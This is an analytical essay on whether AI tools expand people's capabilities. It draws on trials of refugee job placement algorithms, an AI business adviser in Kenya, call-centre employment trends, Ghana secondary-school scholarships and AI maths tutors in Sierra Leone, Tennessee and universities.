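The trial does not fully separate work from pay, because the job group had earned its money and the cash group mostly had not. The researchers asked people to rate how much they brought to their families compared with the person they most respected. The job raised this rating by 0.11 standard deviations, while cash appeared to lower it by 0.06. The apparent fall in the cash group accounts for about a third of the gap between the groups, and it occurred only among men. Some men may have felt diminished by living on a handout.

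For women, the money seems to have mattered more. Cash raised their ratings too. Whether or not it came with a job, it also made them more likely to think they should have a say in household decisions and less tolerant of violence from a partner. But women needed their husbands' permission to take part, so the trial probably missed those with the most controlling husbands.

The job was fertile for some capabilities but not others. Six weeks after it ended, former workers still reported less stress and better health than the control group, but they were no more likely than the cash group to have found other work in the camps, where jobs were scarce.

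### Why a worse job may not have the same effect

Hussam and colleagues designed the job to be neither too good nor too bad by the standards of the camps. The work was light and part-time, and it had a clear purpose. Supervisors could dock pay for careless work but did not fire or severely reprimand anyone. The researchers warn against assuming that other kinds of work would have the same effects.

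If a woman sorts waste for an employer who shouts at her and could dismiss her any day, her family might not think more highly of her for doing it. She would also have less reason to take risks. The researchers suggest that workers in the trial took more risks because having a job made them feel more secure, and a job she could lose at any moment would not give her that feeling. The trial did not include a bad job, so this argument relies on the likely causes of the benefits.

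Most participants had almost nothing else to do, so the trial mainly compared work with idleness. It cannot show whether a mother who already works all day at home would benefit from adding a paid job. It also does not show that people should have to work for their benefits, because everyone in the job group had freely accepted the offer.

### How an algorithm places refugees

Many governments decide where newly arrived refugees will live, and the location affects whether they find work. In Switzerland, for example, a French-speaking African refugee gains more from the language in a French-speaking area than in a German-speaking one. Placement officers often know little about such differences.

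In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed a system for assigning refugees to locations. A separate model for each location learns from past records how likely refugees with different characteristics are to find work there. The models then predict each new arrival's chance of employment in every location.

The second step combines the predictions for people who have to live together. In the 2018 version, the score for family g in location j is the chance that at least one member finds work:

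y_gj = 1 − ∏(1 − a_ij)

Here a_ij is the chance that family member i finds work in location j, and the product covers everyone in the family. The formula assumes that one person's success does not affect another's.

Changing how a system combines the predictions can change where it sends a family. Suppose a husband has a 60% chance of work in the first town and his wife has none, while in the second his chance is 40% and hers is 30%. The chance that at least one of them works is 60% in the first town and 58% in the second, so the formula ranks the first higher. The average chance is 30% in the first and 35% in the second, so a system that used averages would rank the second higher. The formula gives little weight to a second earner, who may be the person with the least power at home.

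In the third step, the system assigns every family to a location to maximise the average score, without exceeding the number of places in each location. Some families may therefore not be sent where their own chances are best.

| Chance of finding work | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | 50% | 20% |
| Idris | 60% | 50% |

Hana and Idris would each be more likely to find work in Town A, and Idris has the better chance there. But if he takes the place, the expected number of people in work is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If Hana takes it, the number is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the algorithm sends her to Town A. Each then has a 50% chance of work, whereas drawing lots would have given Hana 35% and Idris 55%.

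### Simulated gains and a real trial

Bansak and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on historical records of refugees in the United States and Switzerland. They trained the models on earlier arrivals, then calculated how later arrivals would have fared if the algorithm had placed them. They said they had not tested the algorithm on new arrivals, and recommended a randomised trial.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues) reported the results of the first such trial in September 2026. The researchers worked with the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration, which placed about 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, between January 2020 and June 2023. The algorithm recommended one of Switzerland's 26 cantons for a randomly chosen half of the cases, and the computer picked a canton at random for the other half,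 roughly as the existing system did. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced a recommendation, and officers followed 97% of the recommendations.

| Share of refugees in work | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| United States, simulated, after 90 days | 34% | 48% |
| Switzerland, simulated, in the third year | 15% | 26% |
| Switzerland, trial, after three years | 44.8% | 49.4% |

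The gain in the trial was 4.6 percentage points, less than half of the 11 points in the Swiss simulation. A simulation relies on predictions of what would have happened in places where people never went, and a system that picks the location with the highest prediction will often pick one where the prediction is too high. The trial was also more constrained, because each national group had to be spread evenly across the cantons and the algorithm had no information about anyone's education, work experience or knowledge of the local language. The two Swiss tests covered different refugees in different years, so the gap does not measure the simulation's error exactly.

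The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of the first three years that adults spent in work. It rose by 2.2 percentage points from 22.3% (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), so the true effect could be close to zero. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, but there was no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because the models were trained on labour market data from before the pandemic. The researchers had not planned to compare these periods, so this difference is less certain.

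The trial also measured something close to capability security. After three years, households in the algorithm group were 4.5 percentage points more likely to include someone with an open-ended contract, and 5.6 points more likely to have included someone who kept one job for at least six months. They were only 2.3 points more likely to have included anyone who had worked at all, a difference that could be due to chance. Better placement seems to have helped people keep jobs more than it helped them get a first one.

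The gain is modest but costs very little. Bansak and colleagues assume running costs of 50 Swiss francs per adult, not counting development, and estimate that the government recovers about 1,300 francs in taxes and lower support payments. More intensive help can do more. In *Fast-Tracked Jobs Help Asylum Seekers Integrate Faster*, Abbiati, Battistin and colleagues (2025) evaluated an Italian programme of personal mentoring and subsidised internships that raised employment by 10 percentage points over 18 months and cost about 3,000 francs per participant.

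The Swiss trial did not report whether refugees had friends, felt at home or wanted to live where they were sent. Officials ignored most preferences under the old system too, so the algorithm did not take away the choice of where to live. But the law makes it hard to move to another canton, and only about 5% of households in the comparison group did so within three years. A refugee who finds a job in a canton far from her friends may have gained one capability and lost part of another. If a government were willing to ask refugees for their preferences, the 2018 proposal allows for a weighted average of those preferences and predicted success.

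Group results also do not show that everyone gained. Employment in the Swiss trial improved across most of the range, from households that worked little to those that worked a lot, but some people, like Idris, may still have had slightly worse chances than a random draw would have given them.

### Job recommendations and competition for vacancies

A government places refugees once, but people who are out of work may need advice for months. According to J-PAL's *Reducing search barriers for job seekers*, programmes that help people learn where and how to look often improve their chances of finding a job. An algorithm could give such advice to everyone at little cost.

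Predictions help only if people act on them. In an earlier Swiss trial with 35,390 job seekers, researchers gave caseworkers statistical predictions of which training or support would help each person most. J-PAL reports that the caseworkers largely ignored the predictions, which had no effect. Refugee placement officers may have been more willing to follow a computer's recommendations because they had never met the refugees and had to satisfy complicated quotas, whereas the caseworkers knew their clients.

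Job advice may not increase the number of jobs, even when people follow it. Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 20 vacancies, all of which will be filled with or without advice. Without advice, each person has a 20% chance of getting a job. If an app tells 50 of them where to apply, they might get 14 of the jobs, leaving six for the other 50. A trial would then find that 28% of people with the app got jobs, compared with 12% of those without it. The app would appear to be a large success even though the same number of people would have found jobs without it.

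*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), by Steffen Altmann and colleagues, reports an experiment in Denmark that varied the share of unemployed people with access to a website that showed vacancies and suggested occupations. Where fewer than half of job seekers had access, those who did worked and earned about 9% more over the following year. Where more had access, they competed with one another for similar jobs, and much of the benefit disappeared.

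A recommendation system can reduce this problem by spreading people across vacancies, as the placement algorithm spreads refugees across cantons. It can also raise total employment if it fills posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. The Swiss refugee trial gave each group its own quota of places, but refugees in both groups could still compete for jobs with each other and with everyone else in the canton. Its estimate therefore does not show how much total employment would rise if the algorithm placed every refugee.

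Researchers in Zurich and Lausanne have built *Path2Work*, an online platform that matches refugees in Switzerland with jobs. They are running three experiments on it until the end of 2027.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In many poor countries there are few employers, and people make their own jobs by running a stall or a small workshop. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested whether AI could help these entrepreneurs in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, or a standard business guide.

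On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing well at the start did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked it for advice, but the researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that the struggling owners asked about harder problems, where general advice was less likely to help.

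Business skill is a conversion factor because it affects whether an owner benefits from advice. An owner who knows her customers can ignore a suggestion to advertise if she has no stock to sell, while someone with less experience may follow it and lose money she cannot spare. If the aim is to bring people up to a threshold, the losses matter more than the gains because the losses fell on the people with the least.

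GPT-4 is long out of date, and better models may give struggling owners better advice. But a better model would not give them savings or customers, so a new trial should again report results separately for strong and weak businesses. Who benefits most also depends on the task. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites research in which an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with less experienced workers gaining most. Support workers handle similar problems many times a day, so a novice can reuse answers that worked before. But each small business has its own problems, and its owner may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good.

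### Online piecework for disabled people

AI companies also create work directly. On crowdwork platforms, people label pictures, transcribe speech or check a program's answers, usually for a small fee per task. Bondi and colleagues suggest that accessible crowdwork, "done thoughtfully", could give disabled people flexible work without travel. They mention it as an example of how AI could support a fertile capability, and present no evidence about what the workers gain.

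Someone who cannot board the local bus can still work at home, whereas training would not get her to a workplace. She can stop when she is in pain and start again at night. If the platform does not ask about disability, employers cannot reject her because of it. Her wages may pay for a taxi or a better wheelchair, which would open other opportunities.

But when a platform pays by the task, people who work more slowly earn less per hour. Suppose each task pays 10 cents. A sighted worker who needs one minute per task earns $6 an hour, while a blind worker who uses a screen reader and needs three minutes earns $2. Both use the same platform at the same rate, but the blind worker may not earn enough to live on. Bondi and colleagues themselves cite critics who call such platforms exploitative "ghost work".

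The effect of isolation is harder to predict. In the Rohingya trial, meeting people seemed to explain little of the benefit of work. But those refugees already talked to about 14 adults a day, and someone who rarely leaves home might miss having colleagues far more. Crowdwork may also do little for a person's standing in her family if her relatives do not consider it a real job.

Designing crowdwork thoughtfully for disabled people would take more than an accessible website. A platform could pay by the hour, or set its rates so that slower workers earn at least the minimum wage. It could also let workers challenge rejected tasks and contact one another. The work would still be insecure, because AI can increasingly do many of these tasks. And if a city treated crowdwork as a reason not to make its buses accessible, disabled people who need those buses would have a job but still be unable to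 visit friends.

### Call centres and the security of work

For years, call centres offered a route into office work in poorer countries. That route is narrowing, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. The workforce data company estimates that call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009.

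The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office employment. Since the launch of ChatGPT, call-centre employment there has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing, a difference that a general slump would not explain.

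Workers who leave do not usually move into better-paid jobs. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and 10.8% go into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

But in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, the industry association says that contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4%, and now employ 1.68 million. Both sets of figures can be right, because employment can fall worldwide while it grows in one country, especially if companies move work there from places with higher wages. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making such moves easier by reducing language barriers.

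Growth in the Philippines does not rule out job losses from AI, as The Straits Times points out, because the industry might have grown faster without it. The association has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million across the wider outsourcing industry. But the old target required growth of 9.6% a year, so it may just have been too ambitious. Proposed American restrictions on foreign call centres could also discourage hiring.

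Neither count measures how secure anyone's job is. Vasanti had work and an income before she could rely on keeping them, and an industry can employ more people every year while each of them worries about being replaced. Security also depends on what a worker could do next. A call-centre worker earning $400 a month has much more to fear from losing her job if the alternative pays $250 than if she could easily find another at $390, even if the risk of dismissal is the same (these figures are invented). Revelio's figures on where people go are therefore as informative about security as its figures on how many jobs remain.

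The people who lose most may be those who are never hired. Companies can shrink by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone or changing much for existing staff. The Straits Times reports that in the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has lagged behind that of their peers in other work, mainly because of weaker hiring. The Stanford researchers who found this do not claim that AI caused it. If the same happened in Manila, a school-leaver's capability set would shrink, but no employment record would show her loss.

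Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships so that beginners can still learn once software takes over the simple calls they used to learn from. He would also judge retraining by whether people find work, keep it and earn more.

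## Education: whether AI tutoring opens further opportunities

Education, and reading in particular, is a common example of a fertile capability. A woman who can read can apply for more jobs, write to friends who have moved away, and compare candidates' promises before an election. Riddle (2021), in *Applying the Capabilities Approach to Disability and Education*, adds that literacy gives women more control over reproduction and makes it easier for them to leave a partner who assaults them. Riddle thinks people without an education can still secure other capabilities, but with much more difficulty.

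An AI tutor that taught people well could therefore do much more than raise their test scores. But students would have to learn from the tutor, and what they learned would have to open further opportunities. Scholarships in Ghana provide good evidence on the second step. The main trials of AI tutors in 2026 test only the first, because they don't measure outcomes beyond test scores.

### Why education is valuable

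Education can be valuable in itself. A retired man who learns to read novels may enjoy them for the rest of his life, even if he never uses the skill for anything else. Education is also useful for other ends. For example, a farmer who can read the instructions on a bag of pesticide can avoid poisoning himself.

Some of education's usefulness is positional, so it shrinks as more people become educated. Suppose a ministry has 100 posts and considers only people who finished secondary school. If 1,000 of them apply, each has a 10% chance on average. If free schooling doubles the number of applicants but the ministry still has only 100 posts, the average chance falls to 5%.

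As with the job-seeker app described earlier, a trial may count a participant's job at the ministry as a gain even though someone else has lost it.

### Secondary-school scholarships in Ghana

Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2024), in *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories*, followed 2,064 young people from rural Ghana for 15 years. In 2008 they were 17 on average, and all of them had won a place at a state secondary school but had not enrolled, nearly always because they could not afford it. The researchers gave 682 of them, chosen at random, scholarships covering four years of fees.

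The table combines their results with those in J-PAL's *Multigenerational Benefits to Secondary Schooling in Ghana*. Where it gives two percentages, the first is for people without a scholarship and the second for people with one. Tertiary courses include university degrees and training for nurses and teachers.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Finished secondary school by 2017 | 39.8%, 67.2% | 49.7%, 77.9% |
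| Score on a reading and maths test in 2013 | 0.19 standard deviations higher | 0.11 standard deviations higher |
| Finished a tertiary course by 2023 | 11.8%, 22.6% | no clear effect |
| Had a government job in 2023 | 6.7%, 13.4% | no clear effect |
| Earnings in 2023 | about 30% higher | no clear effect |
| Had been pregnant by 2013 | 6.9 percentage points lower | – |
| Number of children by 2022 | no difference | no clear effect |
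| Children who died before the age of three | 4%, 2.2% | no clear effect |
| Their children's cognitive scores at five and seven | 0.24 and 0.25 standard deviations higher | no clear effect |

Secondary education was fertile for women. Government jobs in Ghana are secure and come with benefits, and women who had one earned about three times as much as other working women. But only about one scholarship winner in 15 got a government job because of the scholarship. Women also started so far behind men that, even with the 30% gain, female winners earned about 2,500 cedis in six months, compared with about 4,500 for men who had not won a scholarship.

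The scholarships benefited the women's health and families as well as their work. Winners reported doing more to prevent illness, and the women among them were less likely to have had an unwanted first pregnancy by 2013. In *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education*, Duflo, Dupas and colleagues (2024) attribute the better health and cognitive scores of the women's children mainly to what the mothers knew and could do. The men's children did not benefit, probably because fathers were rarely the ones who looked after them.

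Women's average earnings showed no clear gain until 2020, so a study that ended after ten years would have missed it. Another early result did not last. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2021) reported in *The Impact of Free Secondary Education* that the scholarships reduced the number of children women had. By 2022, women with and without scholarships had the same number, so the scholarships had only delayed births.

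### Why men gained less

Among students who finished school only because of the scholarship, about half of the women went on to a tertiary course, compared with about 5% of the men. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a family with little money may pay for a son's schooling even when his sister is more talented, because women are less likely to stay in paid work. If so, many of the girls who needed a scholarship were good enough for a tertiary course, while most of the boys who were good enough had already found the money for school.

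The scholarship also affected family finances, however. About 45% of young people without one finished school anyway, and for families whose children would have finished without it, the scholarship was a gift worth roughly a year's average income. Some of these families may have spent the savings on a daughter's later studies, so some of the effect on women's tertiary education could come from the money rather than from secondary school.

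### Gains that did not appear

Before the scholarships began, 70% of the students expected to have a government job by the age of 25 if they finished secondary school. Only 6% of those who finished had one by 26. Scholarship winners were no more likely than the other students to be working for pay in 2019 or 2023. The estimated effects on men's earnings are too imprecise to rule out a loss, no effect or a substantial gain.

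Many graduates spent years trying to qualify for tertiary courses. In 2019, 52% of winners still planned to apply, compared with 37% of the others. Most of those planning to apply lived with their parents and said they were studying for their application instead of working. Male winners were 11 percentage points more likely to have gone to a big city to look for a job, but no more likely to be living in one in 2023.

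The scholarships had no clear effect on life satisfaction or mental health. In 2019, winners who had jobs were less satisfied with them, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and more likely to be looking for other work. Duflo and colleagues think that winners had kept higher aspirations. This would be the reverse of an adaptive preference, since people who had seen better possibilities were harder to satisfy. The capabilities approach would not count their dissatisfaction as evidence that schooling had failed, but waiting years for a job that never comes is still a harm.

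Scholarship winners usually made up less than 1% of their year at school, so they barely affected the competition for government jobs. Ghana made schooling free for everyone in 2017, which could increase that competition. If the number of government jobs stays the same, we should not expect women in general to gain as much from finishing school as the scholarship winners did. Duflo and colleagues warn of longer queues for these jobs and suggest limiting how many times a person can apply. The effect on child survival should hold up better, since a mother's knowledge of how to keep a baby healthy is just as useful if other mothers have it too.

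### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 all found gains, but of different sizes.

| Trial | Students | How they used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 | In pairs, in half of their maths lessons, under a teacher's direction | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Low-scoring students in 18 middle schools | Individually, in remedial maths sessions, when they chose to ask for help | Maths scores 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher over a school year |
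| 19 universities | University students | With AI tools that their own instructors had designed | Learning 0.26 standard deviations higher at the level of the class |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of them, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. The teacher set each lesson's aims and wrote the first prompts. Students then worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class discussed what it had learned. About 69% of students used the tutor for at least 12 hours, the amount the researchers had requested.

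The gain in maths would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations). Google and Fab AI equate this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Their comparison implies that a typical student in these countries progresses by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

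Students who were already good at maths gained most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, and about 0.06 for one who started one below. All of the benefit came from grade 8. In grade 7, classrooms with the tutor did slightly worse than those without, though that grade had only 16 classrooms. The results are disappointing if the aim is to bring everyone up to a threshold, because the tutor did least for the students with furthest to go. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, accepts that this is a problem and wants tools that help most where the need is greatest.

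The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the AI. Classrooms with the tutor also got tablets or computers, a new lesson structure and more work in pairs. A trial that gave the comparison classrooms the same changes, but with ordinary maths software, would help to isolate the AI's effect.

### When students do not ask for help

In a Tennessee trial lasting two school years, Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. The trial took place in daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. The comparison group often had other maths software.

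The gains were about as large as those from practising on Khan Academy without an AI tutor, which is unsurprising given how little students used Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an American education news outlet, that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants a tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

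These students may have lacked an opportunity to get help, or they may have turned one down. A student who knows she is stuck but would rather guess has the capability to get help, while one who cannot put her confusion into words lacks it, even with the chat window open. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders have noticed students struggling to formulate questions. The first student may need a teacher who insists that she ask, while the second needs a tutor that can identify what she has misunderstood from her mistakes. At about $15 per student per year, the programme was still good value as maths practice.

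### AI tools designed by instructors

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes the third trial. Instructors developed AI tools for problems in their own classes, such as giving students explanations and feedback outside class hours. Learning improved by 0.26 standard deviations at the level of the class and 0.32 at the level of the student. The trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

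Teachers decided how to use the AI both in these classes and in Sierra Leone, and their involvement may explain why the gains were larger than in Tennessee. But the trials also differed in subject, software and the age of the students. To isolate the effect of teachers' involvement, researchers would have to give the same tutor to similar classes, with teachers directing its use in only some of them.

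*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) combines 14 other studies and also finds a positive average effect, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor should not rely on this figure, because the effect clearly depends on how students use the tool.

### Doing something with help and being able to do it alone

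An AI system can improve a student's work without teaching her anything. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that gave some high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised. These students solved more practice problems than other students but did worse in later exams without GPT-4. A version that gave tutor-like guidance avoided this harm.

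Two more recent experiments also compared students' work during practice or homework with their results on a later test. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied 153 students who were learning to write mathematical proofs, about half of whom got access to AI support earlier than the rest. Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the other experiment with one class in the Tennessee district.

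| Experiment | During practice or homework | On a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 | Students solved more problems | They did worse |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Homework scores were 2.6 points higher | Scores were 2.5 points lower, which could be due to chance |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, AI help after mistakes | Students were more likely to get the next question right | A small gain a week later, which could be due to chance |

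Solving a problem with an AI system and solving it alone are both functionings, but a student who can solve it only with the system loses the capability to solve it when her subscription ends.

Help can be useful even when the person receiving it doesn't learn to do the task alone. A phone that tells a blind woman what a street sign says is useful to her even though she still can't see the sign. A worker who will always have AI at her desk may likewise lose little by relying on it. But a student usually has to pass exams without AI to get such a job, and she may need to understand the subject to notice when the AI is wrong.

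Evaluators should test students with and without the tool. In an invented example, two classes can each solve 50% of a set of problems at the start of term. One class uses a program that gives answers, and the other uses a program that gives hints.

| At the end of term | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class that got answers | 85% | 48% |
| Class that got hints | 70% | 60% |

The class using the program that gives answers would get higher homework marks, even though it has learned nothing. Asking students how much they have learned would not reliably show which program taught them more either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised test scores but not students' own ratings of what they knew.

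### From a test score to an opportunity

Even if the students in Sierra Leone keep everything they learned, a girl in grade 8 must still pass her exams, finish school, and find an employer or a college that will take her. Sierra Leone began abolishing school fees in 2018, so fees should be less of an obstacle than they were for the students in Ghana. But fewer than two thirds of students in Sierra Leone finish even junior secondary school, and a better maths score will not help a girl stay in school if her family needs her to work.

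The results from Ghana show why test scores are a poor guide to later outcomes. Scholarships raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average, less than the tutor did in Sierra Leone, though the tests and students were too different for an exact comparison. Women later made large gains. Men also learned more, but had no clear gains in work. The scholarships also helped people get the certificate they needed to apply for a tertiary course. An AI tutor doesn't award a certificate that a college would accept, so it has to help students pass the exams that lead to one.

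Higher exam scores may also help students only by placing them ahead of others. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use to choose applicants. A cheap AI tutor could help a student who cannot afford a human one compete with students who can. But if every applicant used one, schools would still have the same number of places, and applicants as a group would benefit only from learning things that were useful outside the exam.

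Researchers could learn much more by staying in touch with the students. After a year they could test them again without AI, and school records would show who passed the next exam and enrolled in the next grade. Later surveys could ask about work, health, marriage and who decides how to spend the money. In Ghana, researchers kept in touch with participants by giving each of them a mobile phone, plus about a dollar of credit twice a year, and interviewed 94% of them after 11 years.

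Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half of students normally go on to senior secondary school, and a tutor raises the share to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

students in each group, and more if they assigned whole classrooms instead of individuals. The trial in Sierra Leone had 1,763 in total.

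The comparison group would also have to go without the tutor for long enough. One teacher in Sierra Leone told impatient students in the other classrooms that they might get Gemini the following term. This would be fair to them, but once they had it, the trial could measure only the effect of starting a term earlier. Where there are too few devices for every school, researchers could avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which schools get them first.

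In Tennessee, students leave the remedial sessions when their maths is good enough, which frees part of their day for something else. Students in the grades with Khanmigo were about 2 percentage points more likely to leave. This is an early sign of what higher scores might lead to, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero.

### Education for people with intellectual disabilities

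Riddle argues that a lack of meaningful education is a corrosive disadvantage for everyone, and especially for people with intellectual disabilities. The damage depends on how secure a person's other capabilities are. Someone with a supportive family, good health and the respect of her neighbours may manage with little schooling. People with intellectual disabilities often face stigma and exclusion, so they have less to fall back on. Poor schooling then makes others even less likely to respect them or give them a say.

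Students with intellectual disabilities may miss out on every kind of value that education has. A student who is never taught to read misses the pleasure of reading as well as its uses. Riddle cites American figures showing that 35% of students with intellectual disabilities who graduated from secondary school received an alternative certificate instead of a diploma, the highest share of any group of students. If employers ask for a diploma, these students are at a disadvantage no matter how much they learned.

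Riddle accepts that a just society owes people all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities, but wants some to come first because they make the others easier to secure. Riddle presents this as a disagreement with Nussbaum, who called it a "grave error" to use any one of the ten as the measure of people's relative positions. But Nussbaum's later remarks on fertile capabilities allow for this kind of priority, so their positions are close.

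The argument is more convincing about the harm of poor schooling than about the benefits of better schooling. As Wolff and de-Shalit warned, providing something does not always undo the damage caused by lacking it. Riddle grants that as long as society excludes people with intellectual disabilities, their education may cost more and improve their lives less than other people's. An agency that ranked students by how fertile their schooling would be might therefore put these students last, as with the communication aids described earlier. Riddle's conclusion would be better supported by how badly off these students are and by the value of education to them in itself.

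AI tutors could help some students with disabilities by explaining a point as many times as they need. But Riddle thinks that students with intellectual disabilities need a different approach to teaching, whereas students with physical disabilities can often learn the same material as other students in much the same way once they have the right equipment. A tutor that waits for typed questions about grade-level maths would not provide that different approach. About a quarter of students in the Tennessee trial were in special education, but that category covers many conditions, so an average could hide that the tutor was useless to some of them. A better trial would begin with what each student wants to be able to do, such as handling money or taking a bus alone, and then check whether she can do it.
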